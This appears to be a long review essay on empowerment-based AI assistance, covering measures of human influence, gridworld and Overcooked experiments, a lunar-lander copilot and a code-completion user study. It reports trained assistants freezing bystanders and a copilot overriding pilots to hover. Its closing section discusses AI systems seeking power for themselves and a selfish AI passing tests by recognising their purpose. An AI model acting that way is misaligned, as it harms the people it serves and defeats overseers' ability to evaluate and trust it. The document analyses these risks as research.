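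The box works like a mislabelled panel with too many buttons to learn by trial and error. Suppose she types a description of the future she wants, and the box produces a future that doesn't match it, with a different future for each description. An observer with the box's encryption key could work out exactly what she asked for, so goal revelation would be as high as possible while attainment was zero. Cannell's restriction to what a person could realistically plan might exclude the box, but applying it would require a model of her reasoning, as measuring attainment does.

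The commenter's second point was that people may prefer to limit their own power, for instance so that they can't destroy the sun with a typo. Attainment handles this less well. Suppose a person has four buttons that always work, and the AI adds a fifth that destroys the sun, after which she hits a wrong button 1% of the time. If destroying the sun is on the list of goals, her individual power at ζ = 2 rises from 2 bits to 2.29, because a fifth attainable goal outweighs a small loss of reliability on the other four.

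Heitzig and Potham's long-term score is a better safeguard, since it also counts the power that everyone would lose afterwards. They expect their AI to provide a dangerous option only if it estimates that the person most probably won't harm herself with it, and to be less likely to provide one if she could harm others. This protects her from the typo only if the AI estimates the risk correctly. The score doesn't help someone who wants less power for moral reasons.

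### Do the measures agree in ordinary cases?

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues designed their counterexamples to separate the measures, so they also tested how often the measures disagree in 1,000 randomly generated environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person could take eight actions, each with random probabilities of leading to five outcomes. Each outcome was one of her possible goals, and she always took the action most likely to lead to her goal.

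The inequalities held in all 50,000 states. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation was 0.497 and the floor was 0.274. The observer began with 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the goal, and most of it remained. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty came from the randomness of the outcomes, and 0.138 bits came from two goals sometimes leading to the same action. Such overlap could matter more elsewhere. If a hundred goals produce only two kinds of behaviour, an observer can learn at most 1 bit.

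Empowerment and goal revelation ranked the states in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.75, and the same state ranked highest on both in 57.8% of environments. Goal revelation and the floor had a correlation of 0.62 and the same top state in 41.8% of environments. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare this to a coin flip, but two unrelated measures would share a top state out of 50 only 2% of the time. Most of the mismatches were also close, and the state with the highest goal revelation was, on average, at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

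Empowerment can be a reasonable guide when every outcome matters to someone and people know what their actions do. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that the simulated worlds met both conditions by design. Even there, the agreement fell as they added actions and outcomes. Real environments usually don't meet the first condition. People care whether a room is clean, but not where each speck of dust is, so most of what they could influence is irrelevant to what they want.

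### Who writes the list of goals?

The attainment measure avoids counting specks of dust only if the list of goals leaves them out. Suppose a designer adds each of the 1,024 wall patterns to the list as a separate goal. A panel that offers only patterns then gives a person 10 bits of individual power, while one that takes her to any of the four rooms gives her 2 bits. The measure now ranks the pattern panel above the room panel, which is the same mistake empowerment makes.

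Heitzig and Potham want the AI to rely mostly on the structure of the world rather than on knowledge of what particular people value. They suggest drawing up the list of goals from what language models have learned about typical human goals. That seems much easier than learning one person's values in detail, but someone still has to decide which differences between outcomes matter. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an AI could game the choice of goals, and they leave this problem and a possible fix to a companion manuscript.

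They also propose a way to monitor a system after its release, using records of what users wanted and what happened. Let $p$ be the share of attempts in which users got what they wanted, and $q$ the share in which a goal picked at random from the list would have come true anyway. Goal revelation is then at least

$$p\log_2\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

This version also works when several goals can come true together. If users succeed 90% of the time and a random goal would come true 50% of the time, the floor is 0.53 bits. But the floor can also be positive for a system that never gives users what they want. If there are four goals and exactly one comes true each time, the floor for such a system is 0.42 bits. Anyone using the measure would therefore have to check that $p$ is higher than $q$, and would also have to find out what users wanted, for instance by asking them. Ruiz-Serra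 and colleagues advise against training a system on this score, because the system could learn to distort the measurement.

Heitzig and Potham mention a compromise between serving every possible goal and guessing a single one. The AI could start with equal weights on all the goals and adjust them as it learns about the person. These weights would let it prefer 6 rooms that include the canteen to 13 that don't, as the tastes of the visitor in the last section required. The weights would also be a model of what she values, though a rough model might be enough.

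## Experiments with assistants for simulated people

The proofs about human empowerment don't show how much a working assistant would help people. Researchers have tested this mostly on simulated people, which are programs that pursue a goal the assistant isn't told. The researchers know the goal, so they can measure whether the assistant helped, and they can repeat the test as often as they like.

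### Counting the places someone can reach

In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) ran the early test that Cannell found after he had arrived at the same idea. Their assistant is rewarded for giving another agent more choice, which they measure in three ways. The simplest is to count the states the other agent can reach within a set number of steps. The second is the entropy of where it will be after those steps, which gives less weight to places it seldom ends up in. The third, and the quickest to compute, is the entropy of its next action.

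In one small gridworld, only the assistant could open a door that blocked the other agent. Opening the door added everything behind it to the count, so the assistant had a reason to open it without knowing what the other agent wanted there.

An assistant with a short horizon blocked the entrance to a dead-end tunnel because a person inside could reach fewer places. With a horizon of three steps, someone at the closed end of a long tunnel can reach only 4 rooms, compared with 25 for someone on an open floor. Blocking the tunnel is bad for anyone who wants something at the far end. A longer horizon weakens the incentive to block it, because a person who has time to walk back out loses little by going in. But if the horizon is too long, every position scores the same, as in the 100-step maze.

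In a game of tag, Franzmeyer and colleagues compared an assistant that sought only to give the chased agent more choice with one trained directly on that agent's reward. They report that the first protected the agent from its pursuers better. This may be because an assistant that learns from captures gets feedback only occasionally, while the amount of choice changes all the time. Tag also suits the measure unusually well, because an agent that wants to avoid capture needs room to move. Similarly, the pendulum's task happened to call for its most empowered position.

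Another weakness of these measures is that they also count variety the other agent doesn't control. An assistant could raise the entropy of someone's later position by pushing her around at random.

### Learning to estimate a person's influence

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) measures the effect of the person's own actions with effective empowerment, the mutual information between what she does now and the state of the world later, given how she actually behaves. Standard empowerment is instead the maximum of this mutual information over every way she could behave.

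This solves the problem of the 1,024 wall patterns from the last section. If she never presses the pattern buttons, they add nothing to her effective empowerment, so the assistant gains nothing by enabling them. For the same reason, it has little incentive to offer her anything she wouldn't try. The score also depends on how varied her behaviour is. A visitor who always takes the left of two working doors has no effective empowerment over them, even if she only wants the room on the left.

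When the state is a picture of a kitchen, nobody can list the possible futures and their probabilities, so Myers and colleagues instead train neural networks on a matching task. Given a batch of moments from recorded play and a later state for each, the networks learn to match each moment to its later state. The time gap is random and averages about ten steps if γ is 0.9. One network sees the person's action at that moment and another doesn't. If seeing the action makes the matching easier, the action affected the later state.

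The networks turn each moment and each later state into a list of numbers. Multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the score for a match, and the assistant's reward is the difference between two such scores:

$$r=\big[\phi(s,a_R,a_H)-\phi'(s,a_R)\big]\cdot\psi(s^+)$$

Here $a_H$ is the person's action, $a_R$ is the assistant's, and $s^+$ is the later state. The list $\phi$ takes her action into account, $\phi'$ doesn't, and $\psi$ describes the later state. Once the networks have learned the task well, this difference equals, apart from a constant,

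$$\log\frac{P(s^+\mid s,a_R,a_H)}{P(s^+\mid s,a_R)}$$

Suppose the visitor is equally likely to press either of two buttons, and she later ends up in the left room. If the buttons work, knowing which one she pressed raises the probability of that outcome from ½ to 1, so the reward is 1 bit. If the assistant has jammed the panel, knowing her choice doesn't change the probability, so the reward is zero.

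The assistant uses reinforcement learning to maximize this reward over time, while the networks keep learning from the new play. A version that considered only the reward at its next step did far worse.

### When more influence means more reward

Myers and colleagues also prove a link between effective empowerment $\mathcal{E}$ and the average reward $J$ that the person collects:

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}\le\frac{\beta}{e}\,J$$

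In this formula, β measures how strongly she favours better actions (at 0 she acts at random), and $e$ is about 2.718. Reward ranges from 0 to 1, and empowerment is measured in nats, which are about 1.44 bits each.

The proof considers the case where γ is close to 1, so the distant future counts almost as much as the near future. The direct effect of her present action eventually wears off. After that, her action still carries information about the future, but only because both depend on her goal. So her effective empowerment can't exceed what her actions reveal about that goal. Her actions can reveal a lot only if she strongly prefers some to others, which requires some of them to lead to much more reward than others.

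The result gives a lower bound on her average reward. If β is 5 and her effective empowerment is 0.25, the bound is 0.27. If the assistant doubles her empowerment, the bound rises to 0.38, but her actual reward could still fall from 0.9 to 0.5, because both figures are above the bound. At a given level of empowerment, the bound is also lower for someone who chooses more consistently. With β at 10 and empowerment at 0.25, it is 0.14.

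The theorem assumes that every way of distributing value over the states is equally likely, including ways that match hardly anyone's goals, so it is open to the same objection as Turner's count of reward functions. It also assumes that she could reach every state, and the proof relies on her long-run prospects being the same wherever she is now. That fails if the building has a cell she can never leave, and an assistant could do the most harm when a step is irreversible, like entering that cell.

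### Blocks and kitchens

In the first test, the person had to reach a goal on a small grid, and the assistant could slide blocks out of her way. Myers and colleagues compared their assistant with AvE ("assistance via empowerment"), which Yuqing Du and colleagues published in 2020. AvE simulates random walks from the person's position and gives a higher score when the end points are more spread out.

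With two blocks on the grid, both assistants ended up performing about equally well, but AvE learned faster. With more blocks, up to ten, the new assistant earned significantly more reward, while AvE did worse than an assistant that acted at random. Two assistants that tried to infer the person's goal or reward also failed on all but the easiest version.

The second test used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The simulated person, a network trained to imitate human play, picked up ingredients and cooked them, while the assistant carried ingredients and dishes. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens.

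| Kitchen | Myers and colleagues | Inferring the reward | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new assistant came first in all three, with scores between 21% and 40% above the random one. Random help is a low standard, and since the pair scored 69 with it in the cramped room, the simulated cook was presumably doing most of the work there. The comparison doesn't include an assistant trained on the true reward, so it is hard to say how much of the possible help the new one provided. AvE scored only 5 in the same room, which shows that an assistant pursuing a bad estimate of someone's empowerment can be much worse for her than one that acts at random.

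In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant learned to wait until the person put an onion in an empty pot and then add another to the same pot. Filling a different pot that was nearly full might have produced a meal sooner, but adding to hers gave her choice of pot more effect on what happened next. Whether this is better help depends on whether she had a reason for choosing the empty pot.

Myers and colleagues give another example of people choosing to have fewer options. A family with a new baby can take fewer kinds of holiday, but nobody would want an assistant to discourage them from having children. The method also requires the assistant to see the person's actions and to learn by trial and error alongside her. An assistant that can restrict what it observes might find ways to raise its score without helping. Reversing the sign of the reward produces an assistant that minimises a person's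 influence, which the researchers suggest someone could use to handicap a political opponent.

Three of the same researchers have since applied empowerment in a larger world. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) scores a state by how many learned skills an agent could carry out from there. Their agent built a house in the game Crafter. But it sought its own empowerment and had nobody to assist, so the result is better evidence that the measure works in a complicated game than that an assistant could use it to help a player.

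### What happens to everyone else

So far each assistant has had a single person to serve. In an office, an assistant that manages one person's calendar might keep reserving the few meeting rooms, which helps its user and makes it harder for her colleagues to meet. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, use this example to introduce bystander disempowerment, the loss of influence that a third person suffers when an assistant helps its user. They define it by comparison with a reference assistant in the same surroundings:

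$$D_B=J_B(\text{reference assistant})-J_B(\text{trained assistant})$$

$J_B$ is the bystander's effective empowerment summed over a run, with later steps discounted. The bystander is disempowered if $D_B$ is above zero. In the experiments, the reference assistant acts at random.

This can detect harm that a count of reachable states would miss. Suppose a colleague can get into the archive only when someone else's assistant happens to open it. The count would still include the archive, but her own actions now have little effect on whether she gets there.

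The theory concerns trade-off actions, which raise the user's present and future empowerment while lowering the bystander's. Suppose the trained assistant takes such actions more often than the reference assistant does, by a discounted total of η, and that each one costs the bystander at least δ. If she gains at most ε from all the other differences between the two assistants, she loses overall whenever

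$$\eta\,\delta>\varepsilon$$

If four extra trade-off actions each lower the bystander's empowerment by 0.5 bits and her other gains are at most 1.5 bits, she ends up at least 0.5 bits worse off. This nearly restates the definition, since ε covers every possible gain from other sources, but it helps show where to look for harm. A typical danger is a narrow passage that the assistant can close, because closing it may give the user a clearer path while cutting the bystander off from part of the floor.

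Yang and colleagues built a set of test worlds called Disempower-Grid. Each is a 5-by-5 grid with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander take the shortest route to their goals, and whenever one of them arrives, a new goal appears elsewhere. Each layout starts with boxes next to the user so that she needs help.

To estimate an agent's empowerment, the program tries each action she could take next, lets everyone move at random until three steps have passed, and records where she ends up. One assistant learns to maximise this estimate for the user. A second learns to help the user reach her goal, which it infers or has access to. Neither takes the bystander into account. The researchers tested both with four levels of ability, using 100 layouts per level. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

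| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Helping with the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The range of 27% to 96% in the paper's abstract therefore covers both kinds of assistant. The range for assistants that pursue empowerment is 27% to 56%.

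The rates count every layout in which the bystander had a loss, however small. An assistant with no systematic effect on the bystander might still show a small loss in about half the layouts because of random variation in training and measurement, so figures around 50% are difficult to interpret. But the differences between the two objectives in the last two rows are too large for chance to explain easily.

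The most striking result is that the goal-helping assistant repeatedly froze the bystander when she tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated her movements as noise that interfered with the user's progress. The empowerment calculation already models her movements as random, so stopping her brings the empowerment assistant less benefit. This favours empowerment, but the advantage comes from how the program estimates it. A program that predicted the bystander's movements accurately might have more reason to stop her.

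The choice of reference assistant also affects the results. In one layout, the bystander starts out trapped in a corner. The trained assistant leaves her there because the user's goal never appears in that corner, while a random assistant sometimes moves the box by chance. This counts as disempowerment, although the bystander would be just as stuck with no assistant. The reference can have the opposite effect when the assistant can freeze her, since a random assistant will presumably do so now and then. The trained assistant then compares more favorably, which may have contributed to the low rate of 27%.

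Other losses occurred because the assistant got in the way. An empowerment-seeking assistant that could push boxes but not pull them pushed them towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. The goal-helping assistant didn't do this. In another layout, the assistant moved boxes to create a narrow gap and stood in it until the user came that way. This behaviour varied a lot between training runs.

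### Serving the bystander too

The obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 further layouts, in which each agent had to pick up a key before it could use its goal. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them (96%). This is far above the rates for empowerment in the first set of tests, so how often the problem occurs depends heavily on the choice of layouts.

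In those 106 layouts, the joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also collected significantly more reward, and the user significantly less. In one layout that the researchers examined closely, both people still did better than they would have with a random assistant, so the assistant was still helping the user.

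People who pay for an assistant may not want it to give strangers equal weight. A plain sum lets the assistant take everything from the bystander if the user gains more than the bystander loses. The aggregates in the last section discourage this. The assistant also has to know what each bystander can do, which becomes harder as the number of bystanders grows.

### What simulated people leave out

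In Disempower-Grid, a person's goal changes only when they reach it, and the next one appears at random. The simulated people never give up on a goal because it has become too hard, or discover a new interest after trying something. If an assistant made a goal unreachable, the person would keep walking towards it. This makes the loss easy to measure, but a real person might give up.

The simulated people also make simpler mistakes than real people do. The planners in Disempower-Grid take the shortest route every time. The simulated cook copies human play, so it probably makes some human errors. The theorem about reward allows for choices that are partly random. But a visitor who trusts the wrong labels on a panel makes the same mistake every time, and more working buttons won't help her. The attainment measure in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* allows for such mistakes,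 but it depends on an accurate model of the person.

Real people also respond to the assistant. Yang and colleagues kept the user's and the bystander's behaviour fixed, but they point out that a real bystander might adapt after losing out repeatedly. She could find another route or complain to the user, which would reduce the harm, or she could stop trying, which could make it permanent.

Advice could affect the user more directly. Suppose a visitor goes to the left room every day because she likes it there. Her effective empowerment over the two doors is zero. If an assistant persuades her to alternate between the rooms, it rises to 1 bit, but she now spends half her days in a room she likes less. The assistants in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* and Disempower-Grid couldn't do this, because they could only move objects, get in the way or freeze someone. *Individual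 Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) examines the loss of control that can come through advice, where an explanation must also account for the assistant's influence over the person.

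## Experiments with assistants for real people

Two research groups have tested empowerment-based assistants with human participants, who flew a simulated spacecraft in one study and wrote short programs in the other.

### A copilot for a lunar lander

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, wanted an assistant that could keep learning while a person used it. Calculating channel capacity would have been too slow, so they used a rough substitute. From each state, their program makes the lander fly on at random ten times and measures the variance of its final positions. The assistant's reward is then

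$$R=R_{\text{original}}+c\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$$

where $\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$ is the variance and $c$ is its weight.

Variance and empowerment can rank situations differently. Suppose a pilot can reach either any of 13 spots in a row, a metre apart, or only two spots, 20 metres apart. Her empowerment is 3.70 bits in the first case and 1 bit in the second, but the variance is 14 square metres in the first and 100 in the second. Unpredictable gusts of wind would also raise the variance. Du and colleagues acknowledge that using variance as a substitute for empowerment assumes equal noise everywhere. On a pendulum, however, variance was highest in the upright position, as true empowerment is.

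The first experiment compared empowerment with guessing a person's goal. A simulated person stood in the middle of a grid, surrounded on all four sides by heavy blocks that only the assistant could move. The table covers 100 trials with random goals.

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |
| Considers two goals, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
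| Considers two goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Considers every square | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |
| Maximises variance | 100% | 6.71 |

The goal-guessing assistants sometimes put a block on top of the real goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, and both stayed stuck. The empowerment assistant was slower but avoided this, so empowerment looks most useful when an assistant is likely to guess the goal wrong.

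In the video game Lunar Lander, a pilot uses a main thruster and two side thrusters to land between two flags. The copilot had access to the lander's position, speed and tilt and the pilot's last 20 commands, but not the location of the flags. It could replace a command that it rated much worse than the best alternative. During training, it also received a reward for landing at the right site, so the study tested empowerment only as a bonus added to a task reward.

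Du and colleagues trained copilots with and without the bonus, first for simulated pilots with different faults. The table shows the share of successful landings with the best copilot of each kind.

| Simulated pilot | No copilot | Copilot without the bonus | Copilot with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Repeats its last command 85% of the time | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
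| Gives a wrong command 30% of the time | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| Uses only the side thrusters | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |

Twenty people then played 25 practice games and 50 games with each copilot, without knowing how the copilots differed. The researchers varied the order so that practice wouldn't favour either one. People landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it (p < 0.0001). The copilot with the bonus slowed and steadied the lander, which gave people more time to steer towards the flags.

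The survey results were less clear. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave the empowerment copilot an average of 6.4 for making parts of the task easier, compared with 5.55 for the other copilot. For leaving them enough control, they gave it 4.7 against 3.6, but this difference wasn't significant after correcting for the number of questions. Some said they had less use of the side thrusters. When Du and colleagues asked participants whether they preferred the empowerment copilot, the most common answer was 7, but the average was 4.9.

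The study doesn't report how often participants landed without a copilot after their practice games, so it can't show how much either copilot helped. *To the Noise and Back* (2023) compared people flying with and without a copilot trained by a different method, with no empowerment bonus. The copilot raised their success rate, and they rated it above flying alone on all five qualities in the survey.

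### Why the copilot hovered

Du and colleagues tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 with the simulated pilots and settled on 0.001. A larger weight generally made the copilot prioritize the lander's stability more, but too large a weight tended to make it override the pilot and hover.

Suppose, for example, that a landing is worth 100 points and a hovering lander has a variance of 50 at each of a game's 1,000 steps. If the variance is given a weight of 0.001, hovering for the whole game earns 50 points, so the copilot should land. At a weight of 0.01, hovering earns 500 points, so the copilot should stay in the air.

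Cannell attributes the hovering to a badly chosen setting, a common problem in machine learning, and points out that the copilot helped when the setting was right. He also thinks the game is too short for empowerment to converge with what the pilot wants. If fuel were limited, a crash meant death and the mission continued for years after landing, landing safely would also be the best plan for empowerment.

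Zhao, who raised the example, objects that the setting is only part of the problem. If human empowerment were safe to maximise, giving it more weight shouldn't stop people from doing what they want. He thinks even a careful definition would probably fail this test, although he says he would be happy to be wrong.

Cannell is right that tuning is normal. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024) notes that earlier systems in which a person and a copilot share control also needed trial-and-error tuning to balance help against the user's autonomy. But Cannell's example changes more than the horizon. Landing ends the game, so a copilot that looked further ahead within the same game would only see more time to hover. Landing becomes empowering when the pilot can do something afterwards, as she usually can in real life, but not when she wants to make her last flight and retire.

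Du and colleagues could also choose a good weight by counting landings, but an AI's designers would have no similar measure of how a person's distant future turns out.

A better test would use a game with limited fuel, in which the pilot can explore after landing. Researchers could give empowerment a very large weight and gradually lengthen the horizon. If the copilot stopped hovering and took pilots where they wanted to go, that would support Cannell. If it landed them wherever they would have the most options, or kept them from making a final landing, that would support Zhao. The researchers would need an accurate measure of empowerment, since the variance might be part of the problem. They should also count hovering separately from crashing, as *To the Noise and Back* does.

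### How much code to suggest

The later study, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Evan Ellis and co-authors, at the machine learning conference ICML, 2026), concerns code completion, in which an assistant suggests the next piece of a program and the programmer can accept it with one key. The study uses empowerment to decide how much the assistant should write before it hands back control. The idea is for the assistant to write whatever is predictable and leave the rest to the programmer.

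They take a finished program, cut it at a random point and ask a language model how likely the rest was, given the text so far. The assistant then trains on the longest continuation that is predictable enough:

$$i^*=\max\{i:-\log_2\hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i}\mid\ell_{1:n})<\eta\}$$

Here $\ell_{1:n}$ is the text before the cut, $i$ is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the continuation, and $\hat\pi$ is the probability the language model assigns to that continuation. η is the threshold for acceptable surprise, in bits.

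Suppose a program adds up a list of numbers, and the cut comes just after `for i in`. The probabilities below are made up for illustration, and some rows group several tokens.

| Next piece of the program | Probability of this piece | Probability of everything so far | Total surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `range(` | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| `n` | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| `):` | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
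| `total` | 0.30 | 0.27 | 1.90 |
| `+= a[i]` | 0.50 | 0.13 | 2.90 |
| `print(total)` | 0.40 | 0.05 | 4.22 |

With η = 0.32, the value in the simulated tests, the assistant learns to finish the first line and stop, leaving the programmer to decide what the loop should do. With η = 4, the value in the user study, it also learns to write `total += a[i]`. The paper describes the assistant as completing only what is obvious. A threshold of 4 fits that description less well than 0.32 does, because it allows any continuation with a probability above 1 in 16.

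The connection with empowerment is that the effective empowerment of the programmer's next action can't exceed the entropy of that action, because someone who could have predicted the action learns little from seeing it. So the programmer loses little influence by letting the assistant write predictable text. But unpredictable text isn't necessarily important. The choice between `total` and `sum_so_far` as a variable name may be hard to predict, but it doesn't change what the program does.

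The prediction also depends on the language model. Ellis and his co-authors don't show the model the problem the program is meant to solve. If they did, the model could probably predict much more of the solution, and the assistant would write more under the same rule. A better language model might have a similar effect. A programmer who wants something unusual, such as starting the loop at 1, would still have to reject or correct the common version.

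This method needs only examples of text that people have written, not ratings from users. In the experiments, however, the language model Gemma-3-27B wrote the training programs, one for each of 4,138 programming problems. The researchers kept the programs whether or not they were correct.

### Results with simulated programmers

In the simulated tests, a large language model played the programmer. It accepted or rejected each suggestion, then wrote up to ten tokens of its own. The table shows results on 554 problems with Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant.

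| Assistant | Problems solved | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the empowerment rule | 28.2% | 31.7% |
| Untrained, no length limit | 17.0% | 29.7% |
| Untrained, at most 10 tokens | 15.6% | 53.7% |
| Trained to write the next 20 tokens | 9.7% | 16.5% |

The simulated programmers also solved the most problems with the empowerment assistant in the other five pairings of programmer and assistant, although its lead was sometimes small. An early version of the paper claimed an average improvement of 192% over training on a fixed amount of text. In the detailed results, only the pairing above improves by about that much over the 20-token version. The average improvement across the three assistants is about 98% with one simulated programmer and 117% with the other. The abstract of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* at ICML omits the 192% figure.

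The model that played each programmer had also written the training programs for its assistant, so the trained assistants could learn that programmer's habits. They wouldn't usually have this advantage with a stranger. The results also omit how many problems the simulated programmers solved without an assistant, so they show which assistant was best but not whether any helped.

### The 18-person study

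Eighteen people took part in the user study. Each worked on one of two problems, moving a player around a grid with lava or simulating a keyboard with unusual keys. They spent up to 25 minutes on the problem alone, then up to 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants. Both assistants used Llama-3.1-8B. One was trained with the empowerment rule, and the other was the model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researcher running the session knew which was which.

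Fourteen of the 18 people (78%) said they would enjoy using the empowerment assistant more (p = 0.015). This p-value matches a one-sided test for a preference for that assistant; a two-sided test would give 0.031. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the 78% figure runs from about 52% to 94%. Eleven people found the assistant's suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance (p = 0.24).

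People accepted 8.08% of the empowerment assistant's suggestions and 6.18% of the other assistant's, a relative increase of 31%, but they still turned down more than nine in ten suggestions from both. The reported p-value of 0.0002 is about what a test would give if it treated every suggestion as independent. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) points out that completions aren't independent, because each one affects what happens next in the editor. The evidence for a real difference is therefore probably weaker than the p-value suggests.

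A higher acceptance rate also doesn't mean that the assistant did more of the work. These are the averages per person:

| | Empowerment assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 208 | 333 |
| Suggestions accepted (calculated) | about 17 | about 21 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

If accepted suggestions were about as long as the rest, people accepted roughly 730 characters from the empowerment assistant and 1,690 from the untrained one. Even after deletions, they would have kept more of the untrained assistant's text. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* uses the share of code that comes from completions as its main measure of quality, and the untrained assistant might well have scored higher on that measure. The paper also cites earlier evidence that acceptance correlates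 with how productive programmers feel. In the simulated tests, the untrained assistant with a 10-token limit had the higher acceptance rate but helped solve fewer problems.

People most likely preferred the empowerment assistant because it interrupted them less. Seventeen of the 18 said they had to delete its work less often. They might like an assistant just as much if it made equally short and infrequent suggestions chosen without the empowerment rule, so it would be useful to compare the two.

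Participants had already spent up to 25 minutes on the problem before they used an assistant, so many probably knew what they wanted to write. That makes it easier to judge whether a suggestion is right, but it means the study leaves out the stage when a programmer is still deciding what to do. The reported results don't include how many people solved the problem with each assistant or how long they took.

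According to the ICML summary, these are, to the researchers' knowledge, the first results showing that an AI assistant can learn to empower people in a real setting. Du and colleagues made a similar claim about their lander study in 2020. There appears to be no later user study of an assistant trained on empowerment, and no one has independently replicated either result.

### Convenience and long-term benefit

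Short tasks are a reasonable test of whether an assistant is annoying, whether it takes over and whether people can finish what they started. But Cannell's argument is about what happens when an AI plans for people's distant future, and his convergence claim is about discount factors close to 1. The coding method sets the discount factor in its measure of empowerment to zero, so its success at suggesting the next few words of a program is very little evidence about that claim.

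After 15 minutes, people may even prefer an assistant that empowers them less. *Who's in Charge?* found that users approved more of conversations with more potential to disempower them. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. The participants linked their continued use to feeling more able to act, but the researchers warn that this feeling may not become a lasting ability.

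Programming with AI may also have drawbacks that appear later. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a review of reports on the practice, found 105 sources that reported on short-term productivity and only 8 on long-term productivity. Of the reports whose direction the review could compare, 34 of 55 were positive about short-term productivity, but 15 of 19 were negative about how easy the code was to maintain. Only about a third of the long-term reports relied on measurements. The review doesn't cover empowerment-based assistants. They might do better, because a programmer who makes the main decisions herself may understand her code better later, but nobody has tested this.

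*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports studies in which people solve a problem with an AI assistant and then a similar one without it. A first step would be to repeat this with the coding assistants, which would show whether people had learned anything they could use on their own. A study over several months could also have programmers return to their old code, change it, and say whether they had built what they set out to build.

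Such a study should also include people who don't enjoy programming. The coding method measures a person's influence over the text of a program, so it leaves the less predictable parts for her to write. A shopkeeper who needs a program to track her stock may not care about the text. An assistant that wrote the whole program would leave her little influence over the text, but it could give her more control over her shop.

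## The risk of making AI more capable and more power-seeking

To build the long-term planner that Cannell proposes, researchers would need better world models, better ways to explore and better estimates of influence. An AI could use all of these to pursue its own goals.

This research could speed up AI development whether or not anyone learns to make AI safe. Agents with curiosity or empowerment rewards already learn skills that nobody assigned, though mostly in small simulations. If better rewards let them do this in the real world, developers could train capable AI without collecting human examples or designing tasks. Cannell's *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022) argues that some motivation of this kind is probably necessary for AI with general, human-level abilities, and calls it "quite obviously dangerous". If Cannell is right, anyone who improves these rewards is helping to develop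 a missing part of that AI.

Another risk is that a helpful AI and a selfish one would use the same empowerment estimator in Cannell's design. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* concludes that research towards the two also converges, so it is difficult to make progress on one alone. If the AI misidentifies the agent it should empower, it may seek power for itself as a final goal. Hayashi and Takahashi attribute this direct drive for power to AIXI, whereas Turner and colleagues' theorems describe seeking power as a means to other goals.

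The mistake can be subtle. Suppose the lock program can either leave the doors working, which gives the visitor 3.70 bits of empowerment and the program 6, or lock her in and keep all the controls, which gives her 0 and the program 10. Leaving the doors working serves the visitor, but a program that maximizes the total empowerment of every agent in the building locks her in, because 10 is more than 9.70. The broad definitions of agency that Cannell favours could easily count the AI as an agent.

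The measure in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* may offer some protection because it needs a model of how people act when they have a given goal. Someone would have to build a similar model of the AI before the measure could reward the AI for its own power. Developers are therefore less likely to make this mistake by accident, but the requirement wouldn't stop anyone from doing it on purpose.

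Developers might also fail to notice the mistake. Cannell concedes that selfish and altruistic AIs would both seek power for themselves at first, and that people would find it very hard to tell them apart by what they did or said. He argues that even two AIs with the same final goal would each start by building up their own influence, because each acts from its own model of the world.

Suppose a developer thinks a new AI is equally likely to be selfish or altruistic. An altruistic AI would behave helpfully in 99% of tests, and a selfish one would in 95%, because the selfish AI gains from people's trust. One helpful result raises the probability that the AI is altruistic from 50% to 51%. A hundred helpful results would raise it to 98% if they were independent, but a selfish AI that has worked out what the tests are for could pass nearly all of them.

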